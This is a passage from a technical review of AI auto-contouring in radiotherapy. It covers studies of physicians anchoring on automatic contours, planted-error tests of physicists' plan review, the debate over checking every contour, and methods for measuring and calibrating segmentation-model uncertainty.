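Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) tested in Essen whether doctors fully correct a bad starting contour. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, 13 doctors adjusted bladder cancer CTVs on scans from ten past treatment sessions. Software had transferred each CTV from a scan taken at the start of the session to one taken after staff had adapted the plan. Two of the three transfer methods stretched the contour to fit the new anatomy, and the third copied it unchanged. Each doctor saw every case three times over three months, each time with a starting contour from a different method, and did not know which method had produced it.

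The team measured the results on 13 patches of the CTV surface where the two stretching methods differed by more than 5 mm. All the patches lay near landmarks, such as the edge of a bone, so the team could establish where the surface should be and confirm that the software had really made the errors.

If the doctors had corrected the contours fully, the starting point would have made no difference. But in 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the contour that started out worse was still worse after editing. The doctors did respond to the larger errors, and made bigger changes to the worse contour in 119 of the 169 comparisons. The changes were just too small. On average,

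error after editing ≈ 0.70 × error before editing

so a 7 mm error shrank to 4.9 mm. The factor varied between doctors from 0.43 to 1.03, which means that the same 7 mm error would become 3.0 mm with the most effective editor and stay at about 7 mm with the least effective. Doctors with more than two years of contouring experience had factors about 0.13 lower than those with less, a fairly modest benefit.

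Guberina and colleagues also merged the 13 doctors' edited contours into a consensus contour, which had a factor of 0.62. This limits peer review, because a second opinion helps little if both doctors started from the same wrong contour.

An important gap in the experiment is that the doctors never drew these CTVs from scratch, so we cannot separate anchoring from the difficulty of seeing the edge on a cone-beam scan. A doctor who cannot tell where the bladder target ends has a fairly good reason to leave the line where it is. The patches were also places where the software had performed poorly. Over the rest of the surface, the two methods typically differed by only 1.8 mm.

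The uncorrected errors sometimes affected the dose. Guberina and colleagues calculated the equivalent uniform dose for each patch of tissue that the contours had wrongly left out. This measure is an average that gives extra weight to underdosed spots. With a 3 mm margin, it was below 95% of the prescription in 38% of the patches before editing and 23% after. Even with a 7 mm margin, it was below this level in 8% of the patches after editing. Most of these patches were tiny, with a median volume of 1.4% of the CTV.

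In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists with over ten years' experience contoured prostates by hand from scratch, then edited an AI tool's drafts for the same patients two months later. The table shows how closely each version of the CTV matched a reference that three experts had agreed on.

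| Mean Dice coefficient for the CTV | First oncologist | Second oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, unedited | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AI draft after editing | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Editing closed about two-thirds of the gap between the draft and each oncologist's own manual work. Yet the two oncologists agreed with each other much more on the edited contours (mean Dice coefficient 0.89) than on the manual ones (0.78). Some of this agreement came from both of them keeping the same mistakes, though departments often count such consistency as a benefit of AI contouring. For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clear edges, the edited contours were about as close to the reference by this measure as the manual ones.

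Arjmandi and colleagues suggest automation bias as one explanation, but note that the oncologists may have deliberately accepted drafts they considered good enough. The Royal College of Radiologists itself advises editing a contour only where the change would affect the plan. The difference matters because a lecture on bias will not change a deliberate decision, but showing the oncologist how that decision affects the dose might. The study cannot settle which explanation is right, because it included only two oncologists and they always did the manual work first.

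One older study, *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, found no such problem. Four oncologists made 96 pairs of judgements on pelvic contours, each pair comparing a contour drawn by hand with one edited from an automatic draft. They accepted 85 of the manual contours and 89 of the edited ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. But they judged organs and lymph node regions, not the prostate, and a reviewer's approval is a weaker test than comparison with an independent reference.

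### Twenty prostate plans, five with errors

Court, Douglas and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether physicists notice when someone has entered the wrong information into an automatic planning tool. Their study, *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, the Houston system described earlier. A user enters the targets, prescription and PTV margins, and the software draws the contours and makes the plan.

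The team made plans for 20 men with prostate cancer. Ten were typical patients, and ten came from a public collection of cases with difficult anatomy, so that the reviewers would have other problems to find. The department's written instructions specified 60 Gy to the prostate, with a margin of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere. In five plans, the team deliberately entered 66 Gy, a 3 mm margin in all directions, or both.

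Five physicists with three months to ten years of experience reviewed the plans in their usual planning software. They had the written instructions but not the form on which the user had entered the values. The team asked them to assume that a physician had already reviewed each plan, and did not tell them that the study was about margins.

**Prescriptions.** Court and colleagues report that the physicists found 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one, but it is unclear how the 80% was counted. Four of the five physicists caught the one wrong prescription among the first ten patients. For the last ten, the paper's table lists one wrong prescription, but its text says there were two, which three of the five physicists identified. If there was one, the five physicists had 10 chances in total to catch a wrong prescription and caught 7, or 70%. If there were two, the 80%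 is correct only if the other two physicists found two errors between them. Either way, at least one physicist in each round approved a plan with 10% too much dose, although the instructions gave the correct value.

Four of the 20 plans had a wrong margin. Two of the five physicists never commented on margins, so they missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also flagged many of the 16 plans with correct margins. Specificity is the share of those 16 plans that a physicist left unflagged, and the last two columns of the table below are calculated from specificity.

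| Physicist | Wrong margins found | Specificity | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 63% | 6 | 40% |
| B | 4 of 4 | 31% | 11 | 27% |
| C | 4 of 4 | 13% | 14 | 22% |
| D and E | 0 of 4 | No margins flagged | 0 | – |

Physicist C's perfect detection means little, because someone who flagged 18 of the 20 plans at random would include all four wrong ones 63% of the time. Physicist A flagged ten, and ten random flags would include all four only 4% of the time, so A could probably tell wrong plans from correct ones to some extent. That ability would still not be much use in a clinic where wrong margins are rare. If 1 plan in 100 had one, A would raise about 37 false alarms for every real error, and colleagues would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

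The errors were large enough to affect whether plans met their dose goals. Every plan met its target goals on the PTV the software had used. On the correct PTV, the median D98% fell from 59.0 to 56.2 Gy for the prostate, below the 57 Gy goal, and from 44.9 to 41.8 Gy for the pelvic lymph nodes, below the 44.65 Gy goal.

Margins are hard to check because they are three-dimensional and small. At the back of the prostate, the wrong margin differed from the correct one by only 1 mm. Two physicists measured the margins with the software's measuring tool. The third recreated them in the planning system, which draws a slightly different expansion from the software that made the plan. This difference probably caused some of the false alarms.

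### Why names and reference outlines did not help

For the last ten patients, the team showed whether each PTV's margin was standard by ending the PTV's name in "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin". The two physicists who had ignored margins still ignored them. The other three raised 13 false alarms in 24 reviews of correct plans, compared with 18 in 24 before. Court and colleagues conclude that the names had no effect, though the numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect.

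The physicists may not have expected a name to contain information about the margin, and the team did not tell them because that would have revealed the purpose of the study. A naming rule that a department teaches and uses every day might work better than an unexplained label.

The team then asked the physicists to review the first ten patients again, with a guide outline added 5 mm outside each CTV. The guide did not reduce the false alarms, and the choice of 5 mm may be part of the reason. A correct prostate PTV would lie 1 mm outside the guide in most directions and 1 mm inside it at the back, while a wrong one would lie 2 mm inside it on all sides. The physicists had to distinguish these gaps even though two planning programs can differ by up to about 1 mm. One physicist who had previously ignored margins started flagging them, but only after learning that they were the issue.

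After a group discussion with the participants, Court and colleagues proposed six remedies, roughly in order of expected benefit:

1. Each hospital sets default margins, so users rarely have to enter one.
2. The software shows an alert when a user changes a default.
3. Reviewers use a checklist of high-risk items.
4. Software verifies the margins in the hospital's own planning system.
5. Training warns users that entry errors are dangerous and that margins are hard to check by eye.
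6. The user guide contains the same warnings.

The team is adding the first two to its software but has not tested whether any of the six reduces margin errors. The order seems sensible because it puts preventing the error first and a document, which many users will never read, last.

All five physicists worked at one hospital, and the study did not test whether oncologists or radiographers would have caught the errors. Court and colleagues argue that more testing is unlikely to overturn a negative result. That is reasonable for the margins, which would be about as hard to measure at other hospitals. The 80% figure for prescriptions is less certain because it comes from only 10 or 15 chances to notice an error.

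### Other planted errors

The same Houston group had already run two experiments with earlier versions of the tool. In *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), the group gave physicists ten automatic plans, five of which contained an error such as treatment of the wrong side of the body or an incorrect dose normalisation. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, the group planted errors at three points before planning and told participants only that they were testing the software's usability. The table combines the results, calculated from individual scores where necessary.

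| Reviewers and task | Errors found | Errors found with an aid |
|---|---|---|
| Eight physicists, automatic plans | 27 of 40 (68%) | 35 of 40 (88%) with a 90-item checklist |
| Fourteen physics residents, automatic plans | 21 of 40 (53%) | 21 of 30 (70%) with an 18-item checklist |
| Nine oncology residents, prescription form | 6 of 8 (75%) | 10 of 10 (100%) with a redesigned form |
| Five radiographers, planning CT | 13 of 15 (87%) | Not tested |
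| Physicists, contours before planning | None in the final round | Not tested |

The checklist probably helps, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages alone. All eight physicists worked without the checklist first, so they had more practice by the time they used it. Residents were randomly assigned to work with or without it, and the checklist group did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some residents in that group also dropped out, which could have made the rest unrepresentative.

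The results for particular errors are still useful. The checklist raised the share of physicists who noticed that the dose was wrongly normalised from a quarter to three-quarters. No resident noticed without the checklist that the target did not cover the regions in the prescription, and one in six noticed with it. Among the physicists, the checklist raised detection of this error from half to all. Reviewers can use a checklist to see where to look, but they cannot judge the contour if they don't know which lymph nodes belong in the target.

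Most of the physicists disliked the 90-item version, mainly because much of it repeated their normal checks. The group cut it to the 18 items most relevant to automatic plans. Only 29% of the residents went through all the training material, which supports the low ranking of user guides in the later list of remedies.

In the hazard-testing study, changing a form's layout improved the oncology residents' error detection. The original form listed the lymph node regions for three head and neck targets in one dense block, and two of the four residents missed a wrong selection. The revised form separated the regions by side of the neck. Five new residents then found every error, though five people checking two errors each is a small test.

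The physicists' failure is more worrying because anyone could have seen the error by scrolling through the scan. The researchers had deleted ten slices from a cervical cancer target, leaving gaps. The first physicist found one of two errors, but a bug had stopped the software from reporting edits, so the researchers fixed it and restarted with new reviewers. All the new reviewers missed the gaps, then rated their confidence in using the software at 4 out of 5 on average.

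Afterwards, the physicists said they had seen the step as an upload to complete, not a safety check. Several did not normally review contours and felt uncomfortable questioning a physician's judgement. The software also presented the contours in a long PDF instead of the planning system they knew. Their approval counted as a check in the workflow, but they had neither the role nor the tools to carry it out. None of these problems is automation bias in the strict sense.

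A check can also fail after the reviewer has noticed the errors. One radiographer pointed them out aloud but then approved all the scans because of distractions during the session.

### Comparison with manual plans

Physicists miss many errors in manual plans too. Nealon and colleagues cite one study in which physicists found 67% of 113 errors during plan review and another in which they found 63%. Baroudi and colleagues describe a test of chart rounds, meetings at which doctors review each other's cases, where 45% of the simulated errors went undetected. The 68% for automatic plans is close to the first two figures, so there is no obvious sign that physicists review automatic plans less well.

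The similarity does not show whether automation itself makes review worse. Testing that would require planting the same errors in automatic and manual plans and giving both to the same reviewers, which none of these experiments did. The types of error, the time available and the reviewers' experience all differed.

In the study with the 63% figure, plan review combined with other checks, such as physician review, radiographers' checks and measurement on the machine, caught 97% of errors. A fully automated workflow has fewer of these checks, and several of them would pass a plan built on a wrong contour. The experimental figures may also overstate how many errors reviewers catch in a clinic. In most of these tests, researchers put errors in a fifth to a half of the cases, whereas a reviewer in a clinic may go weeks without seeing a serious one.

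### Should a person check every contour?

Temple and Rowbottom think departments should eventually stop asking experts to inspect every automatic contour of an organ at risk. They favour stratified checking, in which staff concentrate on the cases most likely to be wrong. They argue that when the failure rate is around 1%, a single reviewer may miss the few failures, and adding more reviewers would take a lot of time for little benefit.

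The Royal College of Radiologists wants clinicians to check every contour, slice by slice and in all three planes. It argues that only clinician review can catch one-off failures, which commissioning tests and whole-organ measures can miss.

Both positions start from the fact that serious failures are rare. They differ over whether a person who looks at everything will find more of those failures than a person who looks at a selected few. Selective checking catches more when

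share of failures selected × share the reviewer finds among them > share the reviewer finds when checking everything

For example, suppose 120 of 10,000 contours are gross failures. Reviewers who check every contour and find 70% of the failures miss 36. Suppose reviewers who check only a suspicious group find 90% of the failures in it, because they have more time and expect to see errors. If the group includes 95% of all the failures, about 17 are missed overall. If it includes only 60%, about 55 are missed. The two approaches miss the same number when the group includes about 78% of the failures. Only the 1.2% failure rate comes from a study, and the experiments above do not provide the other numbers for routine contour review.

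The Liverpool results give some support to selective checking. Of the 24 gross failures, 22 had a visible cause, so a department that identified every patient with such a cause could have selected up to 92% of the failures for checking. In practice it would miss some, because scan requests don't record causes such as a head rolled by 7 degrees.

Software could help select which contours people review. In *Knowledge-based quality assurance of a comprehensive set of organ at risk contours*, Brooks, Tryggestad and colleagues (2024) used 490 accurate sets of head and neck contours to develop a method that flags unusual ones, which they present as an aid to human reviewers. *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system* describes checking contours against those of a second model, but the developers still consider expert review of all contours mandatory because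 their method is imperfect. Reviewers could also use a model's own uncertainty to decide where to look, if that proves reliable.

Temple and Rowbottom would drop full inspection only once sufficiently accurate automatic checks were available. The failure rate they use leaves out smaller errors. They also argue that it is inconsistent to demand near-perfection only from software, because departments tolerate sizeable differences between contours drawn by people.

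For now, the case for looking at every contour is stronger, mainly because nobody has shown that a selection method catches enough of the failures. But the experiments give little reason to think that a quick look at everything is safe. The Royal College of Radiologists already advises some selection. It says reviewers should start with the targets and the organs close to the PTV, and spend longer on cases where the tool is known to perform poorly. It also recommends protected time for review and suggests that staff rename each contour once they have checked it, so that the original name marks a contour as unchecked.

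## How a model's uncertainty is calculated

Software can calculate how uncertain a contouring model is about each voxel and combine the values into one score per organ, which a department can use to direct reviewers to doubtful contours. In published tests, high scores pick out many bad contours and many unfamiliar scans, but they don't help when a model is wrong with high confidence. Brioso, Mondo and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net*, flagged the most uncertain 5% of each scan. Without calibration, those flags left out about a quarter of the target voxels that the model had missed.

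### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data. If only three training patients had artificial hips, the network's labels around a metal hip depend heavily on those three, and a slightly different network might label the area quite differently. Adding more patients with artificial hips to the training set reduces this uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image or from the people who outlined the training scans. The prostate and the bladder wall can look the same on CT, and more CT scans would not reveal the border between them. *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy* (Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues, 2024) counts both disagreement between clinicians and inconsistency by a single clinician as aleatoric. In throat cancer, experts' outlines of the main tumour vary exceptionally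 widely, according to *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case* (2024), so a network trained on those outlines has no single right answer to learn.

Whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric affects what staff should do. When it is epistemic, someone who has contoured many patients with artificial hips can probably do better than the model. When it is aleatoric, that person may be just as unsure, and an MRI or a colleague's opinion may help more. For CTVs, *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) warns that a single outline can hide this ambiguity and bias the people who review it.

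### Softmax probabilities

The softmax function converts the network's raw scores z for a voxel into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

Raw scores of 4 for bladder, 1 for rectum and 0 for background become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The software normally discards these converted values after it picks a label, so a voxel whose label had a value of 0.51 looks the same on screen as one whose label had 0.99.

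The measure of uncertainty that takes the least computation is the model's softmax values, but these are not reliable probabilities. *Automated confidence estimation in deep learning auto-segmentation for brain organs at risk* (2024) describes them as typically poorly calibrated and high for most voxels. Kallehauge, Ren and Lassen-Ramshad (2026), in *Improving confidence in MRI-based auto-segmentation via uncertainty assessment*, identify overconfident predictions in ambiguous regions as an obstacle to clinical use. Softmax values also cannot show that none of the labels fits, because they must add up to 1 whatever the scan shows.

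### Running the model more than once

Most methods in radiotherapy research produce several predictions for the same scan and measure how much they differ.

**Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step, so the network does not rely too heavily on any one part. Developers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same scan through the network many times. Each run uses a slightly different network, and the average of the runs is the final prediction.

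van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, used 50 runs on prostate MRI, with a mean dropout rate of 9%. The amount of disagreement depends partly on such design choices. Schneider, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty estimation for reliable neural network-based radiotherapy dose modelling*, had to leave dropout out of their network's top level because the uncertainty otherwise matched the errors poorly. An uncertainty of 0.2 from one product may therefore mean something different from 0.2 in another.

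**Ensembles.** An ensemble is a set of separately trained models. Many research groups get one with little extra work from nnU-Net, a widely used program for building contouring networks. It can split the training patients into groups and train each model with a different group left out. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) trained ten models this way on 434 prostate patients. By default, nnU-Net runs all the models and averages their outputs, so calculating the spread of those outputs adds little time.

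A checkpoint ensemble takes less computation because it uses copies of a single model saved at different points during training. Brioso and colleagues saved 30 copies and used five.

**Test-time augmentation** runs the same model on altered versions of a scan and compares the predictions. Brioso and colleagues rotated each scan by up to 5 degrees, shifted it by up to 5 voxels and changed its brightness by up to 10%. After each run, the software reversed the rotation and shift so that it could compare the predictions voxel by voxel. If a small rotation changes where the model places the edge of an organ, the image probably gives only weak evidence of where that edge is. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues therefore class this method as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and dropout and ensembles as measures of epistemic uncertainty.

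All three methods take longer than a single run. Schneider and colleagues put the computation at about ten times normal for ten dropout runs and six times for an ensemble of six. If one run took 10 seconds, 50 runs in sequence would take more than eight minutes, a large addition to an online adaptive session. Smaller networks can be much faster. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports only 13 milliseconds per slice for 30 dropout runs, but its network checks finished contours rather than drawing them.

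### Three voxels and ten models

Suppose that M models give a voxel the probabilities p₁ to p_M of belonging to the rectum, with a mean of p̄. The sample standard deviation measures how far the models disagree:

s = √[ Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)² / (M − 1) ]

Entropy measures how undecided the averaged prediction is. With two labels, rectum and not rectum, it runs from 0 bits to 1 bit:

H(p̄) = −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂ (1 − p̄)

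Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the individual models:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

It is high when each model assigns a fairly high probability to its own prediction but the predictions differ, so researchers use it to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The table shows the measures for three voxels, calculated from ten models.

| Voxel | Ten probabilities | Mean | Standard deviation | Entropy | Mutual information |
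|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside an artificial hip | Five 0.9, five 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| On a blurred edge | All 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| On a metal plate labelled as bone | All 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

For the voxel beside the hip, each model is 0.4 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is s = √(10 × 0.16 / 9) = 0.42. The models learned different rules for this area, and more training data might bring them into agreement. For the voxel on the blurred edge, every model gives a probability of 0.5. The mean and its entropy are the same as for the hip voxel, but the standard deviation is zero, so a department that displayed only the standard deviation would mark this voxel as certain. For the voxel on the plate, all three measures are low even though all ten models are wrong.

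van Aalst, Maruccio and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of uncertainty quantification methods for deep learning auto-segmentation*, compared three measures for 19 head and neck organs in ten patients. They scored how well the most uncertain voxels overlapped with the actual errors. Entropy scored 0.45 to 0.46, against 0.35 to 0.40 for mutual information and 0.32 to 0.40 for variance, the square of the standard deviation. The blurred-edge voxel suggests why. Many contouring errors lie at unclear borders, where the models can be equally undecided and so do not disagree.

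The choice between dropout, an ensemble and test-time augmentation made little difference in the study by van Aalst and colleagues. *Enhancing the reliability of deep learning* (2024) reports larger differences between methods for head and neck tumours, with the best results from PhiSeg, a network that generates several plausible outlines. The two studies may not conflict, because the first did not test PhiSeg, and experts disagree more about tumours than about most organs.

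### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates its uncertainty in a single run. Instead of probabilities, it outputs an amount of evidence e for each label, which can be zero. In the usual version with K labels,

S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1), p(k) = (eₖ + 1) / S, uncertainty = K / S

With two labels and 49 units of evidence for each, S is 100, both probabilities are 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.02. With no evidence for either label, both probabilities are still 0.5 but the uncertainty is 1. The network can therefore distinguish an unclear border in familiar scans from a region unlike anything in the training data.

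Developers have to train an evidential network differently from the start. The amount of evidence it reports is also a learned output, so it is not guaranteed to be low on an unusual scan. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues describe evidential networks as promising but still under investigation, whereas dropout and ensembles had already reached clinical research.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the model as it is and uses its past errors to set a limit for new cases. Suppose a department has 99 patients whom the developer did not use for training, each with a contour drawn by staff. For each patient, software measures the largest distance from any point on the staff's contour to the tool's contour. It then sorts the 99 distances and takes the one in position

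k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of patients, α is the error rate the department will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 90% coverage, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the limit is the 90th smallest distance. If that distance is 6 mm, the software draws a band extending 6 mm on either side of the tool's contour for every new patient. In at least 90% of patients, the contour staff would have drawn lies inside the band.

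If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90 in 100. This holds for any model, however it works and however good it is, but a poor model's band will be too wide to be useful.

The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose 20% of patients have artificial hips, and the band covers 95% of the others but only 70% of those with implants. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though 30% of patients with implants fall outside the band. If the hospital then takes over an orthopaedic clinic's patients, and half of all its patients now have implants, coverage drops to 82.5%. A new scanner or contouring guideline can break the guarantee too. The 90% is also an average over possible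 choices of calibration patients, so with 99 of them, the true coverage of a particular band can easily be 87% or 93%.

Borden, Graham-Knight and colleagues applied conformal prediction to heart and lung contours in breast cancer patients (*Uncertainty quantification of U-Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction*, 2026). They calibrated it on individual pixels from 2,407 CT slices, so their guarantee applies to the average pixel rather than the average patient. Because most pixels are easy to classify, 90% of all pixels can be right while a whole section of border is wrong.

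Their most practical result is a possible way to detect false hearts, which the model drew on slices where the staff had drawn none. The team raised the required coverage from 90% to 99.5% and measured how quickly the area classed as certain shrank in each contour. It shrank faster in false hearts than in real ones. A limit on the rate of shrinkage would have removed 136 of 237 false hearts, but also 94 of 944 real ones. Some of the false hearts may have been real, because how much of the heart the staff contour depends on which breast they treat and how.

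Borden and colleagues point out that a hospital can use conformal prediction on saved outputs, without access to the model's internals. Dropout and ensembles need that access. But their version of conformal prediction requires the softmax values, which commercial products may not provide. A band based on distances, like the one above, needs only the finished contours.

| Method | Extra training | Runs per scan in the studies above |
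|---|---|---|
| Softmax values | None | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network has dropout layers | 10 to 50 |
| Ensemble | A full training for each extra model | 5 to 10 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | None beyond one long training | 5 |
| Test-time augmentation | None | 5 |
| Evidential network | New training with a different output | 1 |
| Conformal prediction | None, but it needs contoured calibration cases | 1 |

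### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the voxels it labels with a confidence of 0.8 should have the correct label.

To check this, researchers sort voxels into groups by confidence and draw a reliability diagram, with average confidence along the bottom and the share of correct labels up the side. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, while an overconfident one falls below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of voxels in each group:

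ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a model labels 600 voxels with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 85% of them right, and labels another 400 with an average confidence of 0.70 and gets 65% right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Measured calibration depends heavily on which voxels the researchers include. A scan contains millions of background voxels that any model labels correctly with near-total confidence, so including them can make a model look well calibrated even when it is poorly calibrated at the organ's edge. Brioso and colleagues therefore counted only voxels within 15 mm of the predicted or true border.

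The simplest correction, **temperature scaling**, divides every raw score by a constant T before applying softmax. With two labels and T = 3, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.82. The most likely label stays the same, so the contour doesn't move. Brioso and colleagues used T = 3 with models that outlined the lymph nodes and spleen on scans for total marrow and lymph node irradiation. The ECE fell from 0.062 to 0.031 for a single model, but rose from 0.041 to 0.048 for a checkpoint ensemble with test-time augmentation, probably because averaging had already softened the probabilities. A developer therefore has to choose T for the exact configuration that the hospital will use.

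A model can be well calibrated across a dataset yet overconfident for some patients and underconfident for others. An overconfident model can still be useful for ranking cases. Maruccio, Eppinga and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical assessment of deep learning-based uncertainty maps in lung cancer segmentation*, found that their model was overconfident, yet its average uncertainty correlated strongly with a radiation oncologist's opinion of the contours. If a department only wants to know which ten contours to check first, the order matters more than the exact probabilities. The model needs to be well calibrated if the department wants to act on a statement such as "95% certain".

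### From voxels to one score per organ

A reviewer with 20 organs to check may want a single number for each. Software can average the uncertainty over the organ or calculate what share of the organ is above a limit τ. In general form, for an organ with N voxels and uncertainties uᵢ:

mean uncertainty = (1/N) Σᵢ uᵢ

uncertain share = (number of voxels with uᵢ > τ) / N

Both scores depend on the organ's size. Suppose a large organ has 10,000 voxels. The 1,500 on its border have an entropy of 0.8 and the rest have zero, so its mean uncertainty is 0.12. A small organ with 200 voxels, 120 of them on the border with the same entropy, has a mean of 0.48 even if its contour is just as good. Each organ therefore needs its own uncertainty limit. Averaging can also hide a local error. If 100 voxels inside the large organ have the wrong label and an entropy of 0.9, its mean rises only from 0.12 to about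 0.13.

Maruccio and colleagues proposed two uncertainty scores for lung tumours, mean uncertainty and relative uncertainty volume. Both separated low-uncertainty from high-uncertainty cases well. The clinical comparison involved only one oncologist, so the scores may reflect that person's standards as much as the quality of the contours.

*Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026) describes a more recent network for chest contours. The network's calibration error was less than 0.01 over 2,745 contours from 305 patients. The paper then combined three uncertainty values into a score to predict which contours were poor, defined as having an intersection over union (the shared volume divided by the combined volume) below 0.85, equivalent to a Dice coefficient below about 0.92. The area under the curve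 (AUC) was 0.960, so a randomly chosen poor contour had a worse score than a randomly chosen good one 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 0.960 probably overstates how much the score would help a reviewer, because it pools nine structures. Lung contours are nearly always good and oesophagus contours are often poor, so a score could do well just by separating lungs from oesophagi. Results for individual structures were lower, and the best were for the oesophagus, the CTV and the spinal cord. The paper suggests automatically accepting confident contours of easy structures and sending uncertain contours of targets and oesophagi to a person.

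van Lente and colleagues looked at voxels, not whole organs. They calculated entropy separately for the CTV, bladder and rectum on 65 MRI scans from ten patients, and divided the voxels into a certain and an uncertain group. The Dice coefficient was much higher in the certain group. This is encouraging but not surprising, since both errors and uncertainty collect at organ borders. One of their examples also shows a rectum with an accurate contour and high uncertainty, which would have cost a reviewer time for nothing.

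### Scans unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution case is a patient or scan unlike those in the training data. A model should be more uncertain about such a scan as a whole, so researchers test whether a single uncertainty score per scan can identify these cases.

van Lente and colleagues used the mean mutual information of each scan. They compared their ten test patients with ten healthy volunteers scanned with a different type of MRI sequence. On the volunteers' scans, the mean Dice coefficient fell from 0.86 to 0.65 for the prostate and from 0.87 to 0.64 for the rectum. The score separated the two groups perfectly.

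This was an easy test because the new sequence changed the contrast of the whole image, and a simple rule that read the sequence name from the scan file would presumably have separated the groups too. The volunteers' prostates also differed from the patients', and the volunteers had not followed the patients' drinking schedule. Van Lente and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of unfamiliar scan and recommend trying others, such as scans with severe artefacts or scans of women's pelvises.

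Metal artefacts are a harder and more realistic test. In a 2025 ESTRO congress report, van Aalst describes two models, each trained on 730 head and neck patients. In one training set, 44% of the patients had metal artefacts, and in the other none did. She counted the voxels with an entropy above 0.3 in ten patients with artefacts and ten without.

| | Trained with metal cases | Trained without metal cases |
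|---|---|---|
| Surface Dice, patients without artefacts | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Surface Dice, patients with artefacts | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| AUC for identifying patients with artefacts | 0.82 | 0.89 |

With ten patients in each group, there are 100 possible pairs, and an AUC of 0.82 means that the patient with metal had the higher count in about 82 of them. The count would help sort a worklist, but it would miss too many cases to replace a note on the scan request. Training on metal cases reduced the problem, which suggests that part of the uncertainty was epistemic. The rest may be aleatoric, because streaks hide anatomy however many such scans the model is trained on.

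### Confident errors

The metal plate in the three-voxel example is the hardest case for all these methods. Models in an ensemble can make the same mistake because they were trained on nearly the same patients. If a developer trains ten models and leaves out a different tenth of the patients each time, any two models share eight-ninths of their training data. If the whole set has no patients of a certain type, none of the ten models has been trained on that type.

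A model can also make systematic errors with low uncertainty. If the people who outlined the training scans always left out the renal pelvis, every model trained on those scans will learn to leave it out, and none will show uncertainty there. The same applies when a target should extend to lymph nodes visible only on another scan.

The studies show that confident errors are common. In van Lente and colleagues' study, up to 30% of the wrongly labelled voxels had an entropy of 0.10 or less. They calculated entropy for one organ at a time, apparently with natural logarithms. On that scale, the model gave the organ a probability of at least 0.9 or below 0.03 in these voxels.

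Brioso and colleagues measured how many of the target voxels missed by the model were among the most uncertain voxels in the scan.

| Method | Missed voxels flagged in the top 0.5% | Missed voxels flagged in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 69% | 73% |
| Single model with temperature scaling | 72% | 98% |
| Five-model ensemble | 72% | 76% |
| Five-model ensemble with temperature scaling | 75% | 99% |
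| Checkpoint ensemble | 75% | Over 99% |

Temperature scaling probably raised the result from 73% to 98% by separating tied voxels, since it does not otherwise change which voxels a single two-label model ranks as most uncertain. Without scaling, a large share of the voxels probably had an uncertainty of almost zero. The team had to choose at random among the tied voxels.

Flagging 5% of each scan, as in the last column, leaves a lot to review, although the figures look excellent. Each scan covers about 430 litres, including the air around the patient, so the flagged region is about 21 litres. Roughly 97% of the flagged voxels had the correct label. Flagging 0.5%, or about 2 litres, is more realistic, but even the best methods then left about a quarter of the missed voxels unflagged. All 45 patients came from one hospital, and the team has not yet tested whether the flags help reviewers.

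Because a model's own uncertainty has this limitation, *Automated confidence estimation in deep learning auto-segmentation for brain organs at risk* cites recommendations that checks should be independent of the contouring model.

### Uncertainty in the dose

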